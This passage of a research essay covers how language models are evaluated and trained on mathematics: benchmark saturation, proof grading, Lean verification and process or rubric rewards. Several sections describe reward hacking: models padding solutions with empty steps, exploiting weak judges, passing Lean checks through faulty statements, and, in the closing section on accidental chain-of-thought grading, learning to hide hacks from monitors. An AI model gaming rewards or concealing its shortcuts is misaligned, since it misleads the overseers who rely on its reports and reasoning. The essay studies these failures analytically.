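$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

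Here $\hat p$ is the observed score, 0.95, $n$ is 40 and $z$ is 1.96. The interval runs from 83.5% to 98.6%. A perfect score would give 91.2% to 100%, so the two intervals overlap.

Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this uncertainty, because neither model gets an easier set. But it doesn't help much when both models score close to the maximum. If one model gets 38 of 40 questions right and another gets all 40, the only evidence that the second is better comes from two questions. When two equally good models differ on two questions, one of them will get both right half the time.

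Tier 4 has the same limitation. Two of its 43 remaining problems are public, and the main scores exclude them. On the other 41, a score of 97.6% means 40 right answers and 90.2% means 37, so Astra and Claude Fable 5 are three problems apart.

A larger test would narrow these intervals but would not correct wrong reference answers. OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, and Epoch then audited the benchmark, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to review. The revised version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% comes from the old version and GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% from the new one, so the repairs may explain some of the increase.

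Wrong reference answers matter most near the top of the scale, where few other errors remain. If two of the 40 reference answers on a test are wrong, a model that solves every question correctly scores 95% and ranks below a model that has memorised the published answers, mistakes included, and scores 100%. The grading program can also be at fault. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found problems with two Tier 4 questions that had affected earlier scores, and that its own grader had caused one of them.

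Scores also vary between runs of the same model because it makes random choices as it writes. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reports that two runs of the same small model on the AIME can differ by as much as 15 points. The spread shrinks as scores approach 100%, because the model then answers most questions correctly every time, but it can still exceed the gap between competing models. For example, a model that always solves 38 of 40 questions, and solves each of the other two half the time, will score anywhere from 95% to 100%. Averaging over many runs fixes this but takes more computation.

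Two runs with the same score can solve different problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total. Naskręcki, who wrote one of the Tier 4 problems, analysed eleven attempts at it under identical conditions. The problem requires seven conceptual steps, and its answer is a large exact integer. The eleven attempts together found most of the steps, but only one got the integer right, so an answer-only score gives the other ten no credit.

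The one practical use left for a saturated test is to detect when a model gets worse. If a change to a model's training lowers its score on MATH-500 from 97% to 85%, the model answers 60 fewer questions correctly, far too many for chance or a few wrong reference answers to explain.

### Could the high scorers write proofs?

In early 2025, leading models mostly could not write correct proofs for olympiad problems. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave them the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest and had human experts grade the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 25% of the available points. Every other model earned less than 5%, including R1, despite its high AIME score.

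The contrast became standard evidence for the view that final-answer scores conceal weak reasoning. It supports that view for the models of the time, as do the gradings of olympiad solutions by Guo and colleagues and by Mahdavi and colleagues. But it combines two differences, because the USA olympiad asks for proofs and its problems are also much harder than those of the AIME, a qualifying round for it. A model that never finds the key idea will do badly however its work is marked. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found a milder contrast a few months later. Grok 4 was the best model available at medium-hard competition questions and close to the best at olympiad proofs, where all models were still weak.

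The gap at olympiad level then closed quickly, at least for the strongest systems. In July 2025, unreleased models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of the 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with proofs written in ordinary language. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. *Proof or Bluff?* therefore fairly describes models from early 2025 but is a poor guide to later ones.

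### Ten research problems, graded by specialists

Olympiad problems have short solutions, and students train for years on similar ones. In *First Proof* (2026), a group of research mathematicians called contest questions an artificial domain that does not reflect creative mathematics. They proposed testing AI systems on statements from their own research that they had proved but not published, so that a model would have to write a proof without having seen theirs.

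The first attempt, in February 2026, was informal. The group posted ten problems, let anyone work on them for a week and then released the solutions. Together, AI systems solved at least six. But Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and that it was not always clear how much the people running the systems had helped.

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Mathematicians contributed problems that needed some nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried them on several public models, and the organisers dropped two problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result. None of these models solved any of the remaining ten. Four systems then had 24 hours to solve all ten, with no human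 input. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had produced it, and the organisers gave it one of four grades, from "essentially flawless" to rejected. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. *Nature* described this as the first test to combine research-level problems, proofs absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best system passed six or seven problems and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro passed four or five. The counts are uncertain because some solutions were on the border between minor and major revisions. For a problem on random partial differential equations, one system impressed the referees with a valid argument that differed from the human one. No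 system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

The referees also found that the systems tended to write out the routine parts in meticulous detail and hurry past the hardest step. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" without giving any, or cited papers that did not contain the result. Graders had found the same gaps a year earlier in competition solutions, where the mathematics was much easier. A test of final answers would have missed these gaps whenever the claim was true.

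The third batch followed in October 2026, with five systems and proofs of up to 12 pages. Scores ran from −1 to 1, so that submitting nothing was better than submitting a wrong proof. A solution that scored 0.5 or above counted as correct. The table combines results from First Proof (2026) with the list of systems in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A harness is software that calls a model many times and checks or revises its work.

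| System | What it is | Correct, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | academic harness using GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's model on its own | 7 |
| MerLean | academic harness | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | harness for the open-weight Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Siege's total was low partly because it withheld five solutions; three of the five it submitted were correct. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, but its run cost $1,888 compared with Astra's $36.

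First Proof presents the results as an improvement because ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. That is probably right, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches because the problems and the scoring both changed. It also notes that "correct" allows small errors that are easy to fix, so some of the nine correct solutions may contain such errors. With only ten problems, the sampling error is also larger than on AMC23. Wilson's formula gives intervals of 60% to 98% for ProofCouncil and 40% to 89% for Astra alone, so we can't say with confidence which is better from these scores. The interval for the Kimi K3 system ends at 28%, so its gap from Astra is much larger than chance would explain.

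All of that system's submissions contained major errors, although the run cost about $2,000. The reviewers judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

### Proofs that a program can check

Human referees can miss a gap in a proof, but proof assistants remove most of that risk. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions and results it has already checked, so a proof that skips a step or appeals to standard arguments fails. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the problem they care about.

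On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, produced by an internal version of Astra, with Lean proofs of all ten. No one had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them.

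A far larger release followed on 6 October, with 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 attempted (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

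One of the machine-checked results is the model's proof, in a 199-page paper, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The function's zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a region that narrows to nothing, not in a strip of constant width. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so it is easy to confirm that the model proved the intended theorem.

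It is hard to see how a model could produce such a proof by guessing an answer and adding plausible working, because the proof is itself the answer and the program checks all of it. These results therefore show that the best systems can construct long valid arguments for statements nobody had proved before, which no AIME score could show.

They are much less informative about how often the systems succeed. The 372 problems are about 9% of those OpenAI tried, which is not a poor result for hard open problems. But readers can't work out a success rate from a list of successes unless the developer also publishes the failures. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent that writes, checks and revises proofs, autonomously solved four open problems in a study of 700 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

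*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, aims to measure the rate directly. Bloom, who works on Erdős's problems at the University of Manchester, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026, for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other models resolved none. Epoch AI concedes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that the choice of problems is subjective. The bar was also very high, since Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the test began. Still, Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on this test within a few weeks, and only this test leaves much room to show improvement.

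### What a high score can and cannot hide

The claim that saturation masks weak reasoning was largely right about the models of early 2025, but its strong form is wrong about the leading systems of late 2026. Astra's score on Tier 4 does not hide an inability to reason, because Astra can also write proofs that specialists accept. OpenAI's internal models have also written proofs that a program has checked line by line.

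A weaker form of the claim still holds. A model that can reason soundly does not always do so, and a final-answer score does not show when it has. In June 2026, a system that OpenAI built around the GPT-5.5 generation of models solved four or five research problems, yet Ren and colleagues' judges classed about a fifth of GPT-5.5's correct answers as hacks.

Models with similar answer scores can also get very different results on proofs. Ren and colleagues found that Kimi K3's accuracy was at most about six points below GPT-5.5's, and higher once they excluded hacks. Yet Kimi K3's system solved none of its ten research problems. The comparison is imperfect, since ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3 faced different batches and the software around a model affects its results. The research problems were also harder than most of those in Ren and colleagues' study, so Kimi K3 may have failed because it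 couldn't find the ideas, rather than because it didn't write complete arguments. Grading both models' proofs on problems that both can answer would separate these explanations.

None of this shows what answer-only reward achieves by itself. OpenAI credits Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but neither OpenAI nor its main competitors publish the full design of their rewards. OpenAI may have rewarded Astra for complete proofs, Lean proofs that passed the check, or steps that another model approved, as well as for final answers. DeepSeekMath-V2, whose developers did describe their method, learned from grades given to whole proofs. Systems such as ProofCouncil add further checking after training. The successes of 2026 show that models trained partly by reinforcement learning can reason well enough to prove new theorems, but we don't know how much of that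 ability came from rewarding correct final answers.

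## Does grading the reasoning solve the problem?

Instead of rewarding only the final answer, a developer can use a process reward, which depends on the quality of the written reasoning. This directly addresses the weakness of answer-only reward, and some models trained with process rewards write sounder solutions and better proofs. But a person or a program has to judge the reasoning, and training pushes a model towards whatever the judge accepts, even when the judge is wrong. DeepSeek-AI avoided process rewards for R1 because of this difficulty.

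### Paying for each step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the idea widely known. The researchers trained a scorer on human labels for the individual steps of model-written solutions. When choosing among many solutions to a MATH problem, this scorer picked a correct one more often than a scorer trained on final answers alone. The researchers used it only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

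Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that a scorer can be good at choosing solutions but work badly as a reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on MATH with the usual reward for a right answer plus a score at the end of every step. The score estimated whether the reasoning was correct up to that point. The model ended up less accurate than one trained on the answer reward alone, and its solutions grew much longer.

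One problem was to find the tenth term of a sequence beginning 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The model wrote five plausible steps, which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 each. It then added a long run of one-word steps, such as "ready" or "nothing", which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each. The total reward reached 146.42, although a correct answer could add at most 1.

The scorer had correctly rated the empty steps far below the others. The fault was in adding up the scores, because any positive score, however low, makes another step profitable. Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and removes anything above zero:

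$$r_k = \min(\text{score}_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, a step that scores 0.97 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.12 gets −0.78, so padding no longer increases the total reward. Delta rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. In the sum of these differences, all but the first and last scores cancel, so the total stays bounded however long the solution is.

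Both repairs stabilised training in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But Clip can only reduce reward, so a model can lose less by writing fewer steps, and the answer reward has to keep it from leaving out necessary ones. The scorer was trained on automatic labels. Training it on careful human labels might have reduced the credit it gave to empty steps, but any credit above zero would have left the same loophole.

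### Marking the whole solution against a rubric

If the whole solution gets a single mark, a model doesn't earn more reward just by adding steps. Mang and colleagues first sorted unsound solutions with right answers into six types. They then based a single mark for the whole solution on a rubric, a marking scheme written for one particular problem.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics. Its instructions were to write a ten-point scheme that would be fair to any valid method, and to base the criteria on actions a marker can observe, such as writing the distance formula correctly, rather than on vague qualities such as "rigor" and "clear thinking". One sample problem was to prove that the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4) form a square. Its rubric gave one point for stating a strategy, six for verifying the properties the strategy requires and three for drawing the conclusion. A solution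 that showed only that the four sides were equal could not get full marks, because a rhombus also has four equal sides.

Other criteria targeted the six types of unsound solution. A rubric could require the solver to check that a quantity is not zero before dividing by it, or to cover every case instead of testing a few. It could also require an explicit link between steps, which a miracle step lacks. Mang and colleagues dropped problems for which Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference, leaving about 9,000 of the 10,000 they had sampled.

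They then trained a small model to apply the rubrics. Gemini marked solutions by the baseline model and by itself, and a manual check of 1,320 of these marks found 12 too high and 7 too low. A copy of Qwen3-4B learned to write an analysis and give a mark, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = 1 - \frac{|s_{\text{predicted}} - s_{\text{Gemini}}|}{10}.$$

A mark of 7 where Gemini gave 9 therefore earned 0.8.

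The rubric scorer detected unsound solutions with right answers better than two alternatives did. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged solutions that were unsound with the share of unsound solutions that were flagged, was 0.69. A published step-by-step scorer got 0.38, and an ordinary Qwen3-4B given the list of six types but no rubric got 0.55. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions to which the rubric scorer gave full marks were unsound.

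For the main comparison, Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems for 200 steps. They gave one the standard answer-only reward and the other a reward equal to its rubric mark divided by ten. They measured Verified Pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts has both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On the 2024 AIME, this was 26.7% for the answer-only model and 62.6% for the rubric-trained one, or about 8 and 19 of the 30 questions.

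The gap between ordinary and verified scores also shrank, from 31.2 to 21.3 points. Adding these gaps to the verified scores gives ordinary pass@1024 scores of 57.9% for the answer-only model and 83.9% for the rubric-trained model, so the rubric-trained model also found right answers to many more questions. The answer-only model did slightly worse than the 64% that blind guessing would achieve in 1,024 attempts, presumably because it kept repeating the same wrong answers.

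The mix of errors also changed. Miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50, and unchecked preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations with more room for small slips. These counts exclude every solution that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, on the grounds that a rubric reward could not have corrected them. They therefore show how well training removed the flaws that the rubrics could detect, and may overstate the overall improvement in reasoning.

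### How much sounder did the reasoning become?

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks that the scorer learned to copy, and judged the final results. The rubric-trained model could therefore have done well by adopting habits that Gemini marks highly. Mang and colleagues tested Gemini as a judge against human grades of correct answers from both models, so those grades also show whether Gemini favoured one model. Each model made four attempts per question, and the table splits the grades by model.

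| | Answer-only model | Rubric-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers graded | 403 | 457 |
| Sound, according to people | 251 | 304 |
| Unsound, according to people | 152 | 153 |
| Unsound share, according to people | 38% | 33% |
| Unsound share, according to Gemini | 46% | 45% |

Gemini graded both models too strictly, by about the same amount, so there is no sign it favoured the one trained on its rubrics. However, the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning fell by only four points in the human grades, which could be chance. The number of unsound solutions stayed the same, and the gain came from about 50 additional sound solutions.

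That is still an improvement, and the unchanged share may understate it, because the rubric-trained model answered more questions correctly and the additional ones were probably harder, where unsound solutions are more common. But the human grades don't support the idea that rubric training nearly eliminated lucky answers, which the fall in miracle steps might suggest.

It is also unclear how much the rubrics themselves contributed. Only the rubric-trained model received information from Gemini, a much stronger model. Separating the effect of the rubrics from the effect of that information would require a third model, trained on marks that Gemini gave without a rubric. Mang and colleagues judged this too expensive. They estimated that scoring every step would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem, compared with one call to write a rubric. They add that their scorer stayed fixed during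 training, so it might undervalue valid but unfamiliar reasoning as the model improved. The method also depends on a teacher that can already solve the problems.

### Training a model to find faults in proofs

In November 2025, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek-AI released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They trained it using a scorer that they had trained to look for faults in the proofs, and they needed no reference solutions or problem-specific rubrics.

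The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems from an online competition forum, had an earlier model attempt them, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound argument with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The scorer learned to list a proof's faults and then predict the expert's score $s$. For a predicted score $s'$ in the required format, it earned

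$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

This reward had the same weakness as answer-only reward. The predicted score was a final answer, and the list of faults was the reasoning that should have supported it. For a flawed proof, the scorer could invent a fault, give the correct score of 0 and receive full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the criticisms. It judged whether each fault existed and whether the faults justified the score. Its own quality score $R_{\text{meta}}$ then multiplied the first model's reward:

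$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The meta-verifier's average quality score for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier had itself been trained with a reward for matching experts' scores, so in principle it could also give the right scores for the wrong reasons. DeepSeek-AI stopped at two levels of checking, arguing that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one.

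The model that writes the proofs has to assess them too. It produces a proof and then an analysis of that proof in the scorer's format, ending with a score $s'$ for its own work. If the scorer gives the proof $s$, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(0.76\,s + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\,R_{\text{meta}}\big).$$

The table shows what this pays when the format is right and the meta-verifier is fully satisfied with the analysis.

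| Scorer's verdict on the proof | Model's verdict on its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A response with a flawed proof still gets some reward if it describes the proof as flawed. This matters on hard problems, where every proof in a group may be flawed and a reward for the proof alone would give every response an advantage of zero. If 4 of 16 such responses describe their proofs as flawed and the rest describe theirs as correct, those 4 get an advantage of +1.73, so the model can learn to recognise flawed proofs before it can write correct ones.

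However, the formula does not reward the model for reporting its precise level of confidence. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. Setting aside the meta-verifier's factor, claiming 1 earns an expected self-assessment score of 0.6, claiming 0.5 earns 0.5 and claiming 0 earns 0.4. The model therefore does best by declaring the proof complete despite considerable doubt. The formula also treats a self-assessment as "honest" if it agrees with the scorer, so a proof earns the full reward if both models overlook the same gap.

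As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, and DeepSeek-AI needed new labels to train the scorer to catch them. It ran the scorer on each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any reported faults. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

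The finished model used the same process to solve contest problems. It first wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. If each check had an independent 10% chance of detecting a certain fault, all 64 would miss it about once in 850 cases. But repeating the check doesn't help if the scorer cannot detect that kind of fault at all.

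Human experts graded the final proofs, so the results do not depend on the scorer's grades. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it solved eleven of the twelve problems completely and made minor errors in the other. It scored 118 out of 120, and the best human contestant scored 90.

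These results answer one objection in *DeepSeek-R1*, that proofs are too hard to grade automatically for large-scale training. They do not show how much better process rewards are than answer-only reward, because DeepSeek-AI did not train a matching model on final answers, and the contest results also relied on a lot of computation after training. Solutions to all three contests, including the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, were public before the model's release, so some recall is possible. But a model that recalls a proof must still write a complete one to earn full marks, while a recalled AIME answer earns them without any reasoning.

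### Rewarding proofs that a program accepts

Lean, the proof assistant that checked some of OpenAI's results, can also supply the reward during training. The model writes a formal proof and receives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. The reward is pass-or-fail, as in answer-only training, but an accepted proof establishes its theorem, so training never reinforces a correct answer that lacks valid support.

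The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem. Suppose the task is to prove that $a^2 + b^2 - 2ab$ is never negative for whole numbers $a$ and $b$. The intended proof notes that the expression equals $(a-b)^2$. But in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $3-5$ is 0. If the translator declares $a$ and $b$ to be natural numbers, the expression cannot be negative by definition, and Lean will accept a proof that never mentions the square.

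Contradictory assumptions do more damage, because any statement follows from them. If a faulty translation requires a triangle to have positive area and also puts its three corners on one line, a model can prove whatever the theorem claims about the triangle. Questions that ask for a value have another loophole if the model may write its answer as any formal expression. Asked for the number of integers $n > 1$ for which $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, the model could answer "the number of such $n$" instead of 7 and prove the equality immediately.

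A model could easily earn reward from faulty statements like these during training, especially if a program had translated thousands of problems without human review. Developers can reduce the risk by fixing each statement before the model sees it, having a person compare it with the original problem, and requiring numerical answers to be written as explicit numerals. The checking program also has to reject proofs that add axioms or use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

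Lean gives a proof with one small gap the same score as a page of nonsense, 0, so a problem on which every attempt fails provides no training signal. DeepSeekMath-V2's scorer can give half marks and needs no formal translation, but it can misjudge a proof. Rewarding formal proofs also doesn't teach a model to explain its argument to a person, unless another reward covers the explanation.

### What weak judges reward

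Where formal proof is impractical, a language model usually has to do the judging. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when that judge is weak. They worked in medicine and science, where questions often have no single final answer to check, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. Each question came with a list of weighted criteria. If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge considers criterion $k$ satisfied and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is its weight, the reward was

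$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

One pair of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. This cheap model agreed with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The other pair used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in both subjects. The panel took no part in training.

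With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, but that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
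| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising rate does not by itself prove that the model was learning to exploit the judge, because once real improvement stops, random mistakes make up more of the new credit even if they are no more common than before. But random mistakes alone would not explain why the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. The panel's scores were also consistent with results on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. On that test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

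The weak judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the response met only some of the parts, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. The second kind of mistake resembles a common failure in grading mathematics, where a judge fills in a missing step in an argument and gives the solver credit for it.

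Checking every response with a panel of three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign of hacking. They had the model write responses with the criteria in view, then measured how much less probable those responses became when they removed the criteria. This gap should narrow as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. It tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and stopped narrowing at about the time those scores peaked. This is useful evidence about when to stop training, although a correlation in four main runs does not guarantee that the measure will catch hacking elsewhere.

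A second problem lay in the criteria themselves, and a more accurate judge did not solve it. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when applying the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

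About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to correctness or to things it should avoid. A model can satisfy such criteria by adding material. The trained model's responses became longer and contained more false claims, and Mahmoud and colleagues present the weighting as a likely but unproven explanation.

Mathematics offers some protection from this second problem, because one false step can invalidate a solution and a rubric can include this as a criterion. The rubric for the square, for example, awarded points for error-free calculations and an argument without gaps. But a mathematical rubric that mostly lists theorems to cite and cases to mention could also reward a solution for looking complete.

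Another approach is to keep retraining the judge, as DeepSeek-AI did between rounds. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) retrains its judge continuously to tell human work from the model's. An answer marked wrong gets a reward of 0, and one marked correct gets the judge's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the response. On a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty answer checker, this method raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little cheating, while a model trained the ordinary way ended up exploiting the fault. But human-like work is not always correct. When the judge's estimate was the only reward for fixing computer programs, the model made small, human-like edits but did not fix more bugs.

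### Private reasoning or the solution on the page?

Many reasoning models first work through a problem in private reasoning, which may be long and disorganised and which users often don't see in full, and then present a shorter solution. A process reward can grade either or both. Developers disagree with some researchers about whether it should grade the private reasoning, because people and programs also read that reasoning to detect misbehaviour.

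A mistake at Google showed how grading the reasoning can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's private reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

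Hacking may have increased despite the 61% drop. At the start, about 11 of every 100 hacks were silent and 89 were open. As a rough estimate, if the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the features associated with them, every 100 hacks would have become 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. Open hacks would have fallen by only a tenth, while silent ones would have quadrupled.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the private reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the faulty run. The faulty run was small and was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may be different in a full-scale run. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its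 private reasoning. That ability would make it easier for a model to leave something out.

OpenAI has made the same kind of mistake, with less obvious results. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that some of the company's training runs graded private reasoning despite a policy against it. OpenAI says the affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster ones, but not GPT-5.5. Its analyses found no clear loss in how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI kept its policy because it expects that enough grading of this kind would make the reasoning less informative.

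*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for similar accidents. It adds that preventing them had not been a top priority at Anthropic because the company's case for the safety of its models did not rely much on reading their private reasoning. Redwood also reviewed a draft of OpenAI's report in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which welcomes the disclosure but argues that companies should have outsiders check whether their evidence supports their claims.

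The case for grading private reasoning is that the decisive errors may occur there. A model could guess an answer in private and then write a tidy derivation to fit it, and a judge who saw only the derivation would miss the guess. Some of the rewards that Yu and colleagues tested apply to the private reasoning and are meant to make the answer depend on it. Mang and colleagues' rubric scorer also marked the whole response, which combined the working and the solution in one text.

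Google's result is strongest against grading that punishes a model for revealing a shortcut, because the model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut. If a rubric asks for a derivation, the model has to write one, but it could write a plausible derivation unrelated to how it found the answer. Grading private reasoning could also discourage useful exploration. Mathematicians try ideas that fail, and Mang and colleagues told their judge not to count errors that the model later corrected.

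A strong argument for grading only the presented solution in mathematics is that a valid proof establishes its conclusion however its author found it. A reader can therefore judge whether the answer is justified without seeing the private reasoning, and a lucky guess followed by a complete proof is a sound solution. Grading only the solution is less useful for predicting how a model will do on new problems, where it may not guess as well, or for finding out whether it tends to cheat.

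Hiding the private reasoning from the judge doesn't isolate it from training either. GRPO reinforces the whole response, so a high mark for the solution also strengthens the private reasoning that came before it. If a model tends to write less convincing solutions after privately admitting that it is guessing, training could make such admissions rarer even though no judge reads them. This pressure is less direct than in Google's faulty run, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant under it in the comparison run. None of these experiments measured its effect in a model rewarded for its mathematical proofs.
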